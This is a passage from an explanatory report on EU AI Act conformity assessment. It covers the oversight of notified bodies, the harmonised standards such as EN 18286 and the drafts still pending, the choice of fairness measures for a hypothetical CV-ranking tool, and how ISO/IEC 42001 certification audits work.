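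Oversight of notified bodies continues after designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, a notified body must report to its notifying authority every certificate and approval that it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about refusals, which makes it harder for a company to take a rejected system to another assessor without disclosing the rejection.

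Under Article 36, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the conditions. The Commission can also investigate if it has reason to doubt a body's competence, under *Article 37*. If a body's designation is withdrawn, certificates held by its customers can remain valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

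### Capacity before the deadlines

Many assessors already work as notified bodies under product laws, and lawmakers created a shorter route for them. A body can make a single application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law also provides for such a procedure. A designation under the AI Act then covers all the Section A product laws for which the body is designated.

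Existing notified bodies can also start assessing AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authority checked their independence and competence against certain parts of Article 31 as part of their existing notification. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear how long this interim power lasts. A recital of the amending regulation describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, six months before the rules for the X-ray software apply on 2 August 2028. But Article 43(3) itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applied in time could perhaps continue to assess AI while it waited for a decision. The answer will matter to medical-device companies if designations are slow.

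Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designations to be slow. It argued that the procedures could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB's members have an interest in lighter procedures and longer deadlines, but their concern is plausible. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

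The face-identification company has even less time, because the rules for its software apply from 2 December 2027. If designation for biometric systems also began in early 2027, assessors would have less than a year to get designated and complete their first assessments. Finished standards would reduce the assessors' workload by letting more companies use internal control.

Guidance for assessors may also help. In its proposal for the July 2026 amendment, available on the parliamentary document platform IPEX, the Commission announced guidelines on the competence and designation of conformity assessment bodies.

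A provider can look up designated bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which also gives the scope of each designation.

Fees and waiting times are hard to predict, because no provider has yet had to obtain an assessment under these rules. The Act does not set fees, but Article 62 requires them to take account of the needs of small and medium-sized providers and to be reduced in proportion to their size. Experience with the Medical Devices Regulation suggests that waits could be long. The EU extended that regulation's transition periods in 2023, through Regulation (EU) 2023/607, partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify all the devices in time.

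### When the assessed company chooses and pays

Even with enough notified bodies, the face-identification company would normally choose its own assessor and pay it. A strict assessor could lose customers to a more lenient one that breaks no explicit rule. This arrangement clearly gives assessors an incentive to be lenient, and later evidence from other fields bears on how often payment affects auditors' judgement.

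The rules on independence address part of this problem. They keep an assessor from owning a stake in the product or advising the company on it, and the authorities can remove a body that performs badly. But Article 31 does not limit the share of income a notified body may earn from one client or require it to rotate its auditors. By contrast, Annex IX of the Medical Devices Regulation generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

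The United States gives the decision on medical devices to a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wanted to sell the X-ray software there would apply to the FDA and could not choose a competing agency with a reputation for leniency. Accredited private reviewers may examine some applications, but the FDA makes the final decision.

Public approval still leaves some financial ties. Companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency negotiates its targets for review times with the industry as part of the fee programme. Public approval also does not guarantee independent testing, because the FDA mainly reviews data from the company's own studies and does not usually test the product itself. Software like the X-ray tool would probably follow the *510(k)* route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.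 A notified body that ran its own tests on new images might examine the software more closely than the FDA would.

The main advantage of the American system is that applicants cannot choose who decides, though its main disadvantage is that they all depend on one agency's capacity. Several notified bodies can share the work and specialise, which could be useful for a law that covers toys, lifts and face identification.

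In the EU, market surveillance authorities assess systems for the police. As public bodies, they have no commercial incentive to be lenient, but they face a different conflict of interest because they may later have to investigate software they approved.

For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. Lawmakers could extend this arrangement to all face-identification systems that need outside assessment. Doing so would stop providers from choosing a lenient assessor without requiring the EU to build an agency like the FDA.

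## Against which standards is a high-risk system judged?

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and an "acceptable" remaining risk. It relies on harmonised standards to turn terms like these into definite checks that two assessors would carry out in much the same way. By October 2026, only one of these standards had legal effect, and it covers how a provider runs its company.

### From request to legal effect

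The Commission starts by sending a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For the AI Act, it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Commission officials can attend and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft. Seven of them were observers in February 2026, when the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

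A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, in which national bodies gather comments and vote. For EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, this stage ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The committee then revises the text, and a formal vote normally follows. Once a standard passes, the members of CEN and CENELEC in 34 countries must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

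At that point the standard still has no effect under the AI Act. The Commission first reviews it against a checklist that covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The citation gives only the standard's number and title. Under Article 40, a provider that follows the cited standard then gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

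### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose a market surveillance authority doubts that the CV company checked its training data properly. If the company followed a cited standard on data, the authority must start by assuming that it met the requirements the standard covers. To act, the authority would have to show that the company had not followed the standard, or that the tool breaks the law anyway. Without a standard, the company would have to show that its checks were good enough.

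The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on data, for example, creates no presumption that the system meets the requirements on human oversight. An annex to each harmonised standard, usually labelled ZA, shows which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover.

In private lawsuits, the presumption may carry less weight. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building. The Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the rock was fit for its purpose. That case concerned construction products, so a court could reason differently about AI. But it suggests that an employer could sue over a useless CV tool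 even if the provider had followed every standard. A rejected applicant could also bring a claim under discrimination law, to which the AI Act's presumption does not apply.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### When the Commission may write the rules itself

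Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption as a cited standard. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- No standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

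In addition, the Official Journal must not already cite a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. A provider may depart from a common specification if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification or the part that overlaps.

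The missed deadlines of 2025 met one of the four conditions for adopting common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

This caution is practical, because the Commission would have to find the technical expertise it had asked the committee to supply, and companies that had prepared for the drafts might have to change their plans. But while it waits, providers of face-identification software will continue to need a notified body.

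### Why the standards are late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began work on standards for an Act whose wording could still change. The European Files, a policy magazine, reports that the request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with a request based on the final Act and limited to high-risk systems. The new request also required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they had involved small firms and civil society.

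Some of the work started late. According to Smith, the project to write the quality-management standard was approved only in October 2024, about six months before the original deadline. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001, a possible alternative, unsuitable for Article 17.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. These basic matters were still unresolved two months before the deadline. Drafting by consensus is also slow, and this law required the committee to address discrimination and privacy as well as the technical failures that product standards usually deal with.

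### EN 18286, the first standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The Commission can attach a restriction that withholds the presumption of conformity from part of a standard, so providers should read the decision as well as the standard.

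The standard sets out its requirements in seven main clauses. The table below is based on the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which the committee revised before publication.

| Clause | What the CV company would do |
|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Decide which of its AI systems are covered, identify the legal requirements, and write a strategy for meeting them |
| 5. Management responsibility | Have senior managers adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities |
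| 6. Planning | Set quality objectives and plan how to achieve them |
| 7. Support | Provide enough people, equipment and time, and make sure staff are competent |
| 8. Product realisation | Control risks, design, testing, data and product documents through the tool's life |
| 9. Operation and control | Manage suppliers and updates, monitor the tool in use, report serious incidents, and deal with failures to meet requirements |
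| 10. Performance evaluation | Review the whole system and improve it |

The draft defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a CV tool that satisfies recruiters can still be of poor quality if it breaks the Act.

Its definition of risk also focuses on harm to people. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. To judge severity, the company considers how many people the harm could affect, whether it can be undone, and whether those affected are under 18 or otherwise at particular risk. A tool that wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants could therefore present a serious risk even if each applicant lost only one chance of an interview.

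For each requirement on the system itself, the draft lets the CV company use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. Because most standards are unfinished, much of the company's file would now depend on such evidence.

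The draft also requires a company to make someone in a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that control risks. If the CV company pays contractors to label its training data, it remains responsible for their work. The company must also document its quality management system for auditors and keep the documentation available to authorities and notified bodies.

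Consultation with the people affected is less firmly required, because the draft describes it in an informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no requirements. A note in the draft lists ways to check whether risks to fundamental rights are controlled, such as consulting affected groups, testing in real conditions, or asking independent experts to review the work. The CV company could, for example, discuss its ranking criteria with disabled jobseekers, but the note does not require it to.

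It is legally unclear whether the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its 2024 wording, Article 40 gives the presumption for the requirements on the system itself, which the recitals to the 2025 request, as reproduced by the consultancy IBF Solutions, identify as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in a later part of the Act, outside that range. Smith wrote before publication that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission requested a standard on that article and then cited the standard, so authorities will probably accept the presumption, though an opponent in court could still dispute it.

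EN 18286 now gives the CV company a recognised way to organise its work and show an authority that it has done so. For the company, this is a more modest change than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims when it says the standard "changes everything", because there is still no harmonised standard for measuring whether the company's rankings are accurate or biased.

### The standards still missing

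As the European Parliament reported, the other standards were still drafts in October 2026, which the prefix "prEN" indicates.

| Subject and document | AI Act article | What the CV company needs to learn from it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management, EN 18286 | 17 | How to organise its compliance work | Published and cited |
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | 9 | How to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Unpublished |
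| Data quality and governance, prEN 18284 | 10 | Whether old CVs and hiring decisions are fit for training | Unpublished |
| Bias, prEN 18283 | 10 | How to measure and reduce unfair differences between groups | Unpublished |
| Logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | 12 | Which events the tool must record | Unpublished, though the committee had agreed a draft by October 2025 |
| Transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1 | 13 and 14 | What to tell recruiters and how they can overrule a ranking | Unpublished |
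| Accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 | 15 | How to test whether the rankings are good | Unpublished |
| Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 | 15 | How to resist attacks, such as instructions hidden in a CV | Unpublished |
| Conformity assessment, prEN 18285 | 43 | How to carry out and record the assessment | Unpublished |

The risk-management draft is a new European text, partly because it deals with harm to people, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 starts from an organisation's own objectives. EN 18286 takes several of its definitions from the draft, so a late change to the draft could force CEN and CENELEC to revisit a standard they have already published.

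The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the other standards took as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the rules for Annex III systems apply that December. Companies would then have about three months from adoption to apply the final texts, although many will have started from the drafts.

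### Who writes the standards

The committee's work has political consequences, because an expert who helps decide how to measure bias may affect which applicants get interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had let an opaque process "dominated by a few large companies" settle such matters.

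The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance of interests. Citing the *James Elliott* judgment, it argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people are entitled to know who writes them.

The European Commission (2025) had already accepted that including fundamental rights in product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge", and pointed out that its request told the committee to gather expertise in the field. Its later reply to the Ombudsman added that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. However, the Commission cannot interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Choosing a measure of bias is partly a technical matter and partly a judgement about fairness, so it is hard to say where the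 Commission's power to object ends.

The Commission also defended the role of industry. Companies are the main users of standards, and their engineers often know which tests are feasible. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That result weakens the claim that companies dominate numerically. But "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In certain circumstances, the committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

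Numbers also do not measure influence. A large company can pay someone to attend meetings for years, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They share about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that they still find it hard to take part because the process is long and expensive.

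Some of these groups have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC has experts in all the working groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions' representative leads a task group on inclusiveness.

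People outside the CEN process can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, but the draft can be hard to find. A reader of Smith's article asked where outsiders could read it. Greece's standards body had the full draft of EN 18286 on its website.

iTeh Standards sells the final text of EN 18286 as a download on its *Artificial intelligence* catalogue page, so a rejected applicant may have to pay to read the rules that the CV company followed. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), however, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the ruling in a decision on medical-device standards. Since the Commission has cited EN 18286, people should be able to request the text from the Commission under EU rules on access to documents.

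The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of members, because these have no legal effect. It also says that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Yet people can influence a standard only before it is finished. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants.

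Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she called for more openness, as did the title of the announcement two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She suggested that the Commission use its influence over private bodies that it does not control, but her suggestions are not binding.

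The finding clears the Commission of maladministration, but it doesn't settle the argument about legitimacy, because a fair procedure can still leave experts to make choices that many people would expect elected lawmakers to make. Publishing the experts' affiliations and minutes would at least let the public see who made those choices and why. It might make some experts less frank, but lawmakers work under similar scrutiny.

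### Who sets the thresholds

A standard can specify how to test a system, what result it must achieve, or both. The toy standard, with its small cylinder, does both. The draft of EN 18286 requires verifiable quality objectives but leaves the provider to set them, so the CV company could set a target for its tool of shortlisting 70% of qualified applicants, or 90%.

Accuracy limits belong more naturally in the draft standards on accuracy and bias than in a standard on quality management. But those drafts have to cover systems as different as exam-marking software, face identification and X-ray tools. No single error rate would suit them all, so the standards will probably concentrate on how to choose, justify and test a measure. The Commission's checklist requires clear wording and reproducible tests, which should limit how much discretion the standards leave. Smith adds that a harmonised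 standard must not let providers simply select from a list of controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows. Such rules can make tests consistent without setting the result a system needs to pass.

For the CV tool, the choice of measure could decide whether the result looks fair. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs, and human reviewers judge 400 of the men and 300 of the women to be qualified. The tool produces these results:

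| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortlisted | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 160 (40%) | 120 (40%) |

If the company compares shortlisting rates, the rate for women is three-quarters of the rate for men. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If the company instead compares how often the tool shortlists qualified applicants, it finds no difference between men and women. But this measure relies on the reviewers' judgment of who is qualified, so if they undervalued women who had taken career breaks, the equal rates would hide the bias.

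The company could report the second measure, set a target gap of no more than five percentage points between the groups, and meet it easily. EN 18286 would require the company to document and regularly review this objective, and an auditor could confirm that it had done so. But the auditor could not use the standard to determine whether the company had chosen the right measure.

A fixed limit would have drawbacks too. Hiring differs between jobs, and a company might tune its tool to stay just within the limit while ignoring groups or harms that the measure leaves out. For small groups, chance alone could push a fair tool over the limit. A standard could address some of these problems by requiring several measures and an explanation of any large gap, without setting one number for every job.

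If the bias standard does leave the limit to providers, criticism of the committee will apply even more strongly to them. The company selling the tool would decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, rather than a committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions. If the company had followed a cited standard, it would also benefit from the presumption of conformity, and an authority that thought the gap too large would have to show why.

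## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and how is a company certified to it?

The CV company can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, although most of the European standards are still drafts. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published the standard in December 2023 for any organisation that provides or uses AI. The company chooses its own objectives for its AI work, and an auditor checks whether it has a working system for pursuing them. The standard doesn't limit the gap between men and women on a shortlist either.

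### Requirements and guidance

In ISO standards, the word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill about twelve pages, and a company must meet all of them to be certified.

Four annexes follow. Annex A lists 38 *controls*, which are measures for managing risk, such as testing a system before release. Annex B has 25 pages of advice on implementing them. Annexes C and D discuss possible objectives, sources of risk and use in different sectors. ISO/IEC (2023) labels C and D "informative", so nobody has to follow them. It labels A and B "normative", which normally means that they contain requirements, but a company can depart from both. The company must compare its own controls with Annex A, but it may leave out some of the annex's controls if it gives reasons. It doesn't have to justify departing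 from the advice in Annex B.

The standard also lets a company choose its methods, and the company may draw on other frameworks and its own experience to manage risk or data quality. In principle, one CV company could meet every requirement with a specialist team that tests for bias every week, and another could do so with a spreadsheet that a manager updates twice a year.

### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO gives its management-system standards the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already uses ISO/IEC 27001 for information security will recognise the layout. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the structure as a plan-do-check-act cycle.

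Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning. Under clause 4, the CV company works out what could affect its management of AI, such as new laws or competitors' products, and who has an interest in it, including recruiters and applicants. It considers the intended purpose of its systems and its own role, because a firm that develops a tool needs different controls from one that only uses it. It then decides which activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, the company assesses risks and impacts, sets objectives and plans any changes. Clause 7 covers resources, competent staff, communication and documents.

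The company carries out these plans under clause 8, repeating its assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires the company to measure the results and audit itself, and its senior managers to review the whole system. Under clause 10, the company corrects any *nonconformity*, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and deals with the cause. For example, internal auditors might find that two updates went out without a bias test. The company would test them, find that its release software let engineers skip that step, and change the software.

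### Assessing risks and impacts

Clause 6 requires two overlapping assessments. For the *AI risk assessment*, the company first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks that could affect its AI objectives, estimates the likelihood of each and its consequences for the company, individuals and society, and decides which to treat first.

Suppose the company finds that its tool may rank people with career breaks too low. It considers this likely, and serious because thousands of applicants could lose interviews and the company could lose customers. It might retrain the model without employment dates and check the rankings every month. Managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The company itself makes the initial judgement of what risk is acceptable, as it does under Article 9 of the AI Act.

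The *AI system impact assessment* focuses on the people and societies that a system affects. The company considers the tool's intended use in its social and legal setting, as well as foreseeable misuse there, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. The company must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. It has to share them with interested parties only where appropriate, so a rejected applicant may never see them.

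A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) lists it among the additions of 2025. The standard covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, and how to describe the system, its data, the people affected and the possible benefits and harms. It also includes a template. It contains only recommendations, so an auditor cannot fail the CV company just for using a different method.

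### Choosing controls

RiskProfs, a consultancy, lists all 38 controls in Annex A. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Controls | What the CV company might do |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Adopt an AI policy and review it regularly |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Name the people responsible for the tool and let staff report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | List the data, software, computers and skills that the tool depends on |
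| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess how the tool affects applicants and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Specify, test, release and monitor the tool, and keep logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where old CVs came from and check their quality |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give recruiters instructions and tell customers about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Set rules for its own use of AI and keep to each system's intended purpose |
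| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what with suppliers and employers |

The company records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, where it lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can also add its own controls. An employer that only uses the CV tool might exclude the controls on designing and developing AI, but the company that built the tool would struggle to justify doing so.

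This freedom suits a voluntary standard that has to work for both a hospital and a two-person start-up, but it also makes the statement easy to abuse. A harmonised standard under the AI Act may not allow the same freedom. Matt Davies of SureCloud, a compliance-software company, says his firm regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside a statement that marks half of Annex A "not applicable". SureCloud sells help with this problem, so it may see more weak cases than is typical. Still, an outsider who knows only that a company is certified cannot tell how many of the 38 controls it uses.

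### Deciding what the certificate covers

The company also proposes the scope of its certificate, which need not include the whole business. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the industry group AIQI Consortium, explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This should prevent the CV company from certifying its development team while leaving out the people who test the tool.

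A suitable scope for the company might be "Development, testing, sale and support of an AI system that ranks job applicants, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3." It could instead choose "Use of AI in customer support and internal administration." Either scope could lead to a genuine certificate in the company's name, but the second would not cover the CV tool.

A buyer may have to read a certificate's scope closely. In 2026, Auditdata, a Danish company that makes software and equipment for hearing clinics, obtained a certificate for "Use of Artificial Intelligence to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products" (Auditdata, 2026). The certificate also covers AI "in the provision of consulting services and for internal organizational processes". On one reading, this includes only AI that staff use in their own work, so a clinic buying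 a product with an AI feature would have to ask whether the scope includes that feature. The clinic could also ask to see the statement of applicability that the certificate refers to (version 02, dated 12 March 2026).

### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out the audit process. A certification body first reviews the CV company's application and decides whether it has the expertise to do the audit. The initial audit then has two stages.

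In *stage 1*, the auditors read the company's documents, including its risk assessment and statement of applicability. They check whether internal audits and management reviews are under way, and judge whether the company is ready for the main audit. A company that has never audited itself, for example, can do so first.

In *stage 2*, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. Because they see only a sample, a clean result does not prove that every record was in order. Suppose the company released 24 versions of its model in a year and skipped the bias test for two of them. If an auditor picks five versions at random, the chance of missing both untested versions is (19 × 18) / (24 × 23), or about 62%. An experienced auditor might do better by choosing the versions most likely to have problems,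 such as those released just before a deadline.

If the auditors find a nonconformity, they classify it as major or minor. A major one affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, for example if the company never tests for bias. A single unsigned test report would probably be minor. Before it grants the certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

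Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant certification. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full renewal audit before it expires. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Auditdata's last on-site audit was on 2 April 2026, the certification body made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

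Between visits, the CV company must report anything that might stop its management system from meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include changes of ownership, key managers, sites and major processes. They don't include replacing the ranking model, so the company could probably do that without telling the certification body, as long as it followed its own procedures. Under the AI Act, however, an unplanned change of that kind might require a new conformity assessment.

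According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company that is not yet fully operational may qualify for certification if it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance structures. The first surveillance audit would then be more informative than the initial audit, because auditors could by then examine how the company had handled real complaints and faulty updates.

### What an auditor would examine

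ISACA warns that companies with policies but no regular reviews or measurements often fail their audits, so the CV company would need records of work it has actually done. An auditor might sample the following evidence for three of its controls:

| Control | What the company must do | Evidence an auditor might sample |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Give people a way to report concerns about its AI work | Three reports from staff, with the investigation and outcome of each |
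| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define how it tests the system and when it uses each test | Test plans and results for five releases, with the name of whoever approved them |
| A.7.4 Quality of data | Set quality requirements for its data and make sure the data meet them | The written requirements, the checks on two sets of CVs, and a record of rejected data |

For A.6.2.4, the auditor might read that the company allows a gap of at most five percentage points between men and women, check that the last five releases met this limit, and ask what happened when an earlier release did not. The auditor could also ask how the company chose five points and whether that limit was consistent with its impact assessment.

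But the auditor would not run 10,000 fresh CVs through the tool to measure how often it overlooks a qualified applicant, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a test for this or an acceptable rate. The company could still pass with a poor measure of fairness if it had explained its choice and used the measure consistently.

A buyer who wants the product tested needs a different kind of certificate. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, explains that a product-certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work (ISO/IEC, 2025). The scheme would still need its own requirements for the product.

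The audit does not establish that the tool is legal, either. The auditors must know the laws that apply to AI, and one aim of the audit is to determine whether the management system can ensure the company meets its legal requirements. But a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states: "A management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit." The company could hold a valid certificate while a court was deciding whether its tool discriminated against disabled applicants.

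### Rules for the certification body

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers every kind of management system, so ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add rules specific to AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, assesses applicants using a checklist that goes through both sets of rules clause by clause, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

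The rules on independence are stricter than the AI Act's in one respect. A certification body may not advise a client on its management system or carry out the client's internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consulting to information security, data protection and risk management. An auditor may point out that the CV company has no process for handling complaints, but may not recommend a particular one. The certification body also may not outsource its ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, though it may hire individual auditors and experts.

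Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of AI-related work
- at least 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten audit days or three audits

One year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging whether a company has tested a ranking model properly, and a person could complete it without ever training a model. ISO/IEC 42006 partly makes up for this by also setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. Together, its members must understand machine learning, data quality, bias, impact assessment and the client's field, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. For the CV company, the certification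 body could pair an experienced auditor with an expert in recruitment software.

The audit team leader normally gains experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so experience of three information-security audits is enough during a transition period of up to two years after that. This helps certification bodies meet demand, but some early AI audits may have leaders whose main experience is in information security.

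The length of the audit also matters, because an auditor can sample far fewer records in two days than in ten. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, a draft of which started from the number of people involved in the life cycle of the company's AI systems and then adjusted the result. Based on headcount alone, a firm with 15 engineers and a tool that ranks a million applicants could have a shorter audit than one with 200 engineers and a harmless chatbot. The certification body must also consider complexity and the risks of the client's products, so it can justify giving the smaller firm more time. If it combines the audit with one for information security, the quality of the AI audit must not suffer.

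Before the audit, the certification body asks whether any relevant information is off limits. The CV company might refuse access to its source code or training data, for example. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the company adequately without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the company grants suitable access. This gives auditors some bargaining power, but it also allows them to certify a company without seeing its code or data.

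The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and Auditdata's does. The CV company could therefore mention the certificate on its website, but it could not put the certification mark on its software or suggest that the tool itself was certified.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

Certification bodies can choose whether to follow these rules. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or approve those who do, and in most countries anyone may set up a business that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. An unaccredited body might do careful work, but no recognised accreditation body has checked that it is competent or that it does not sell advice to the companies it certifies.

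An accredited certification body has been assessed by an accreditation body and remains under its supervision. DQS, a German certification company, says its accreditation by the American body ANAB covers competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. The accreditation has to cover ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.

The CV company's customers can check whether an accredited certificate is valid in CertSearch, which the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) describes as a global database for this purpose. If a certificate is not listed, they have good reason to ask the certification body about it, but it may still be accredited because the database may be incomplete. An accredited certificate normally also carries the accreditation body's symbol.

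Accredited certificates existed before the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006 were published. The Dutch accreditation body had approved BSI, the British Standards Institution, for ISO/IEC 42001 by 9 December 2024, seven months before those rules came out (BSI, 2024). The AI Governance Handbook argues that certification became credible only in the second half of 2025, once the rules were in place. This is a little harsh on the earlier certificates, since accredited auditors already had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and have relevant expertise. But there was less reason to expect two certification bodies to set the same conditions for their AI auditors or spend a similar amount of time on an audit.

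### How many certificates there are, and who holds them

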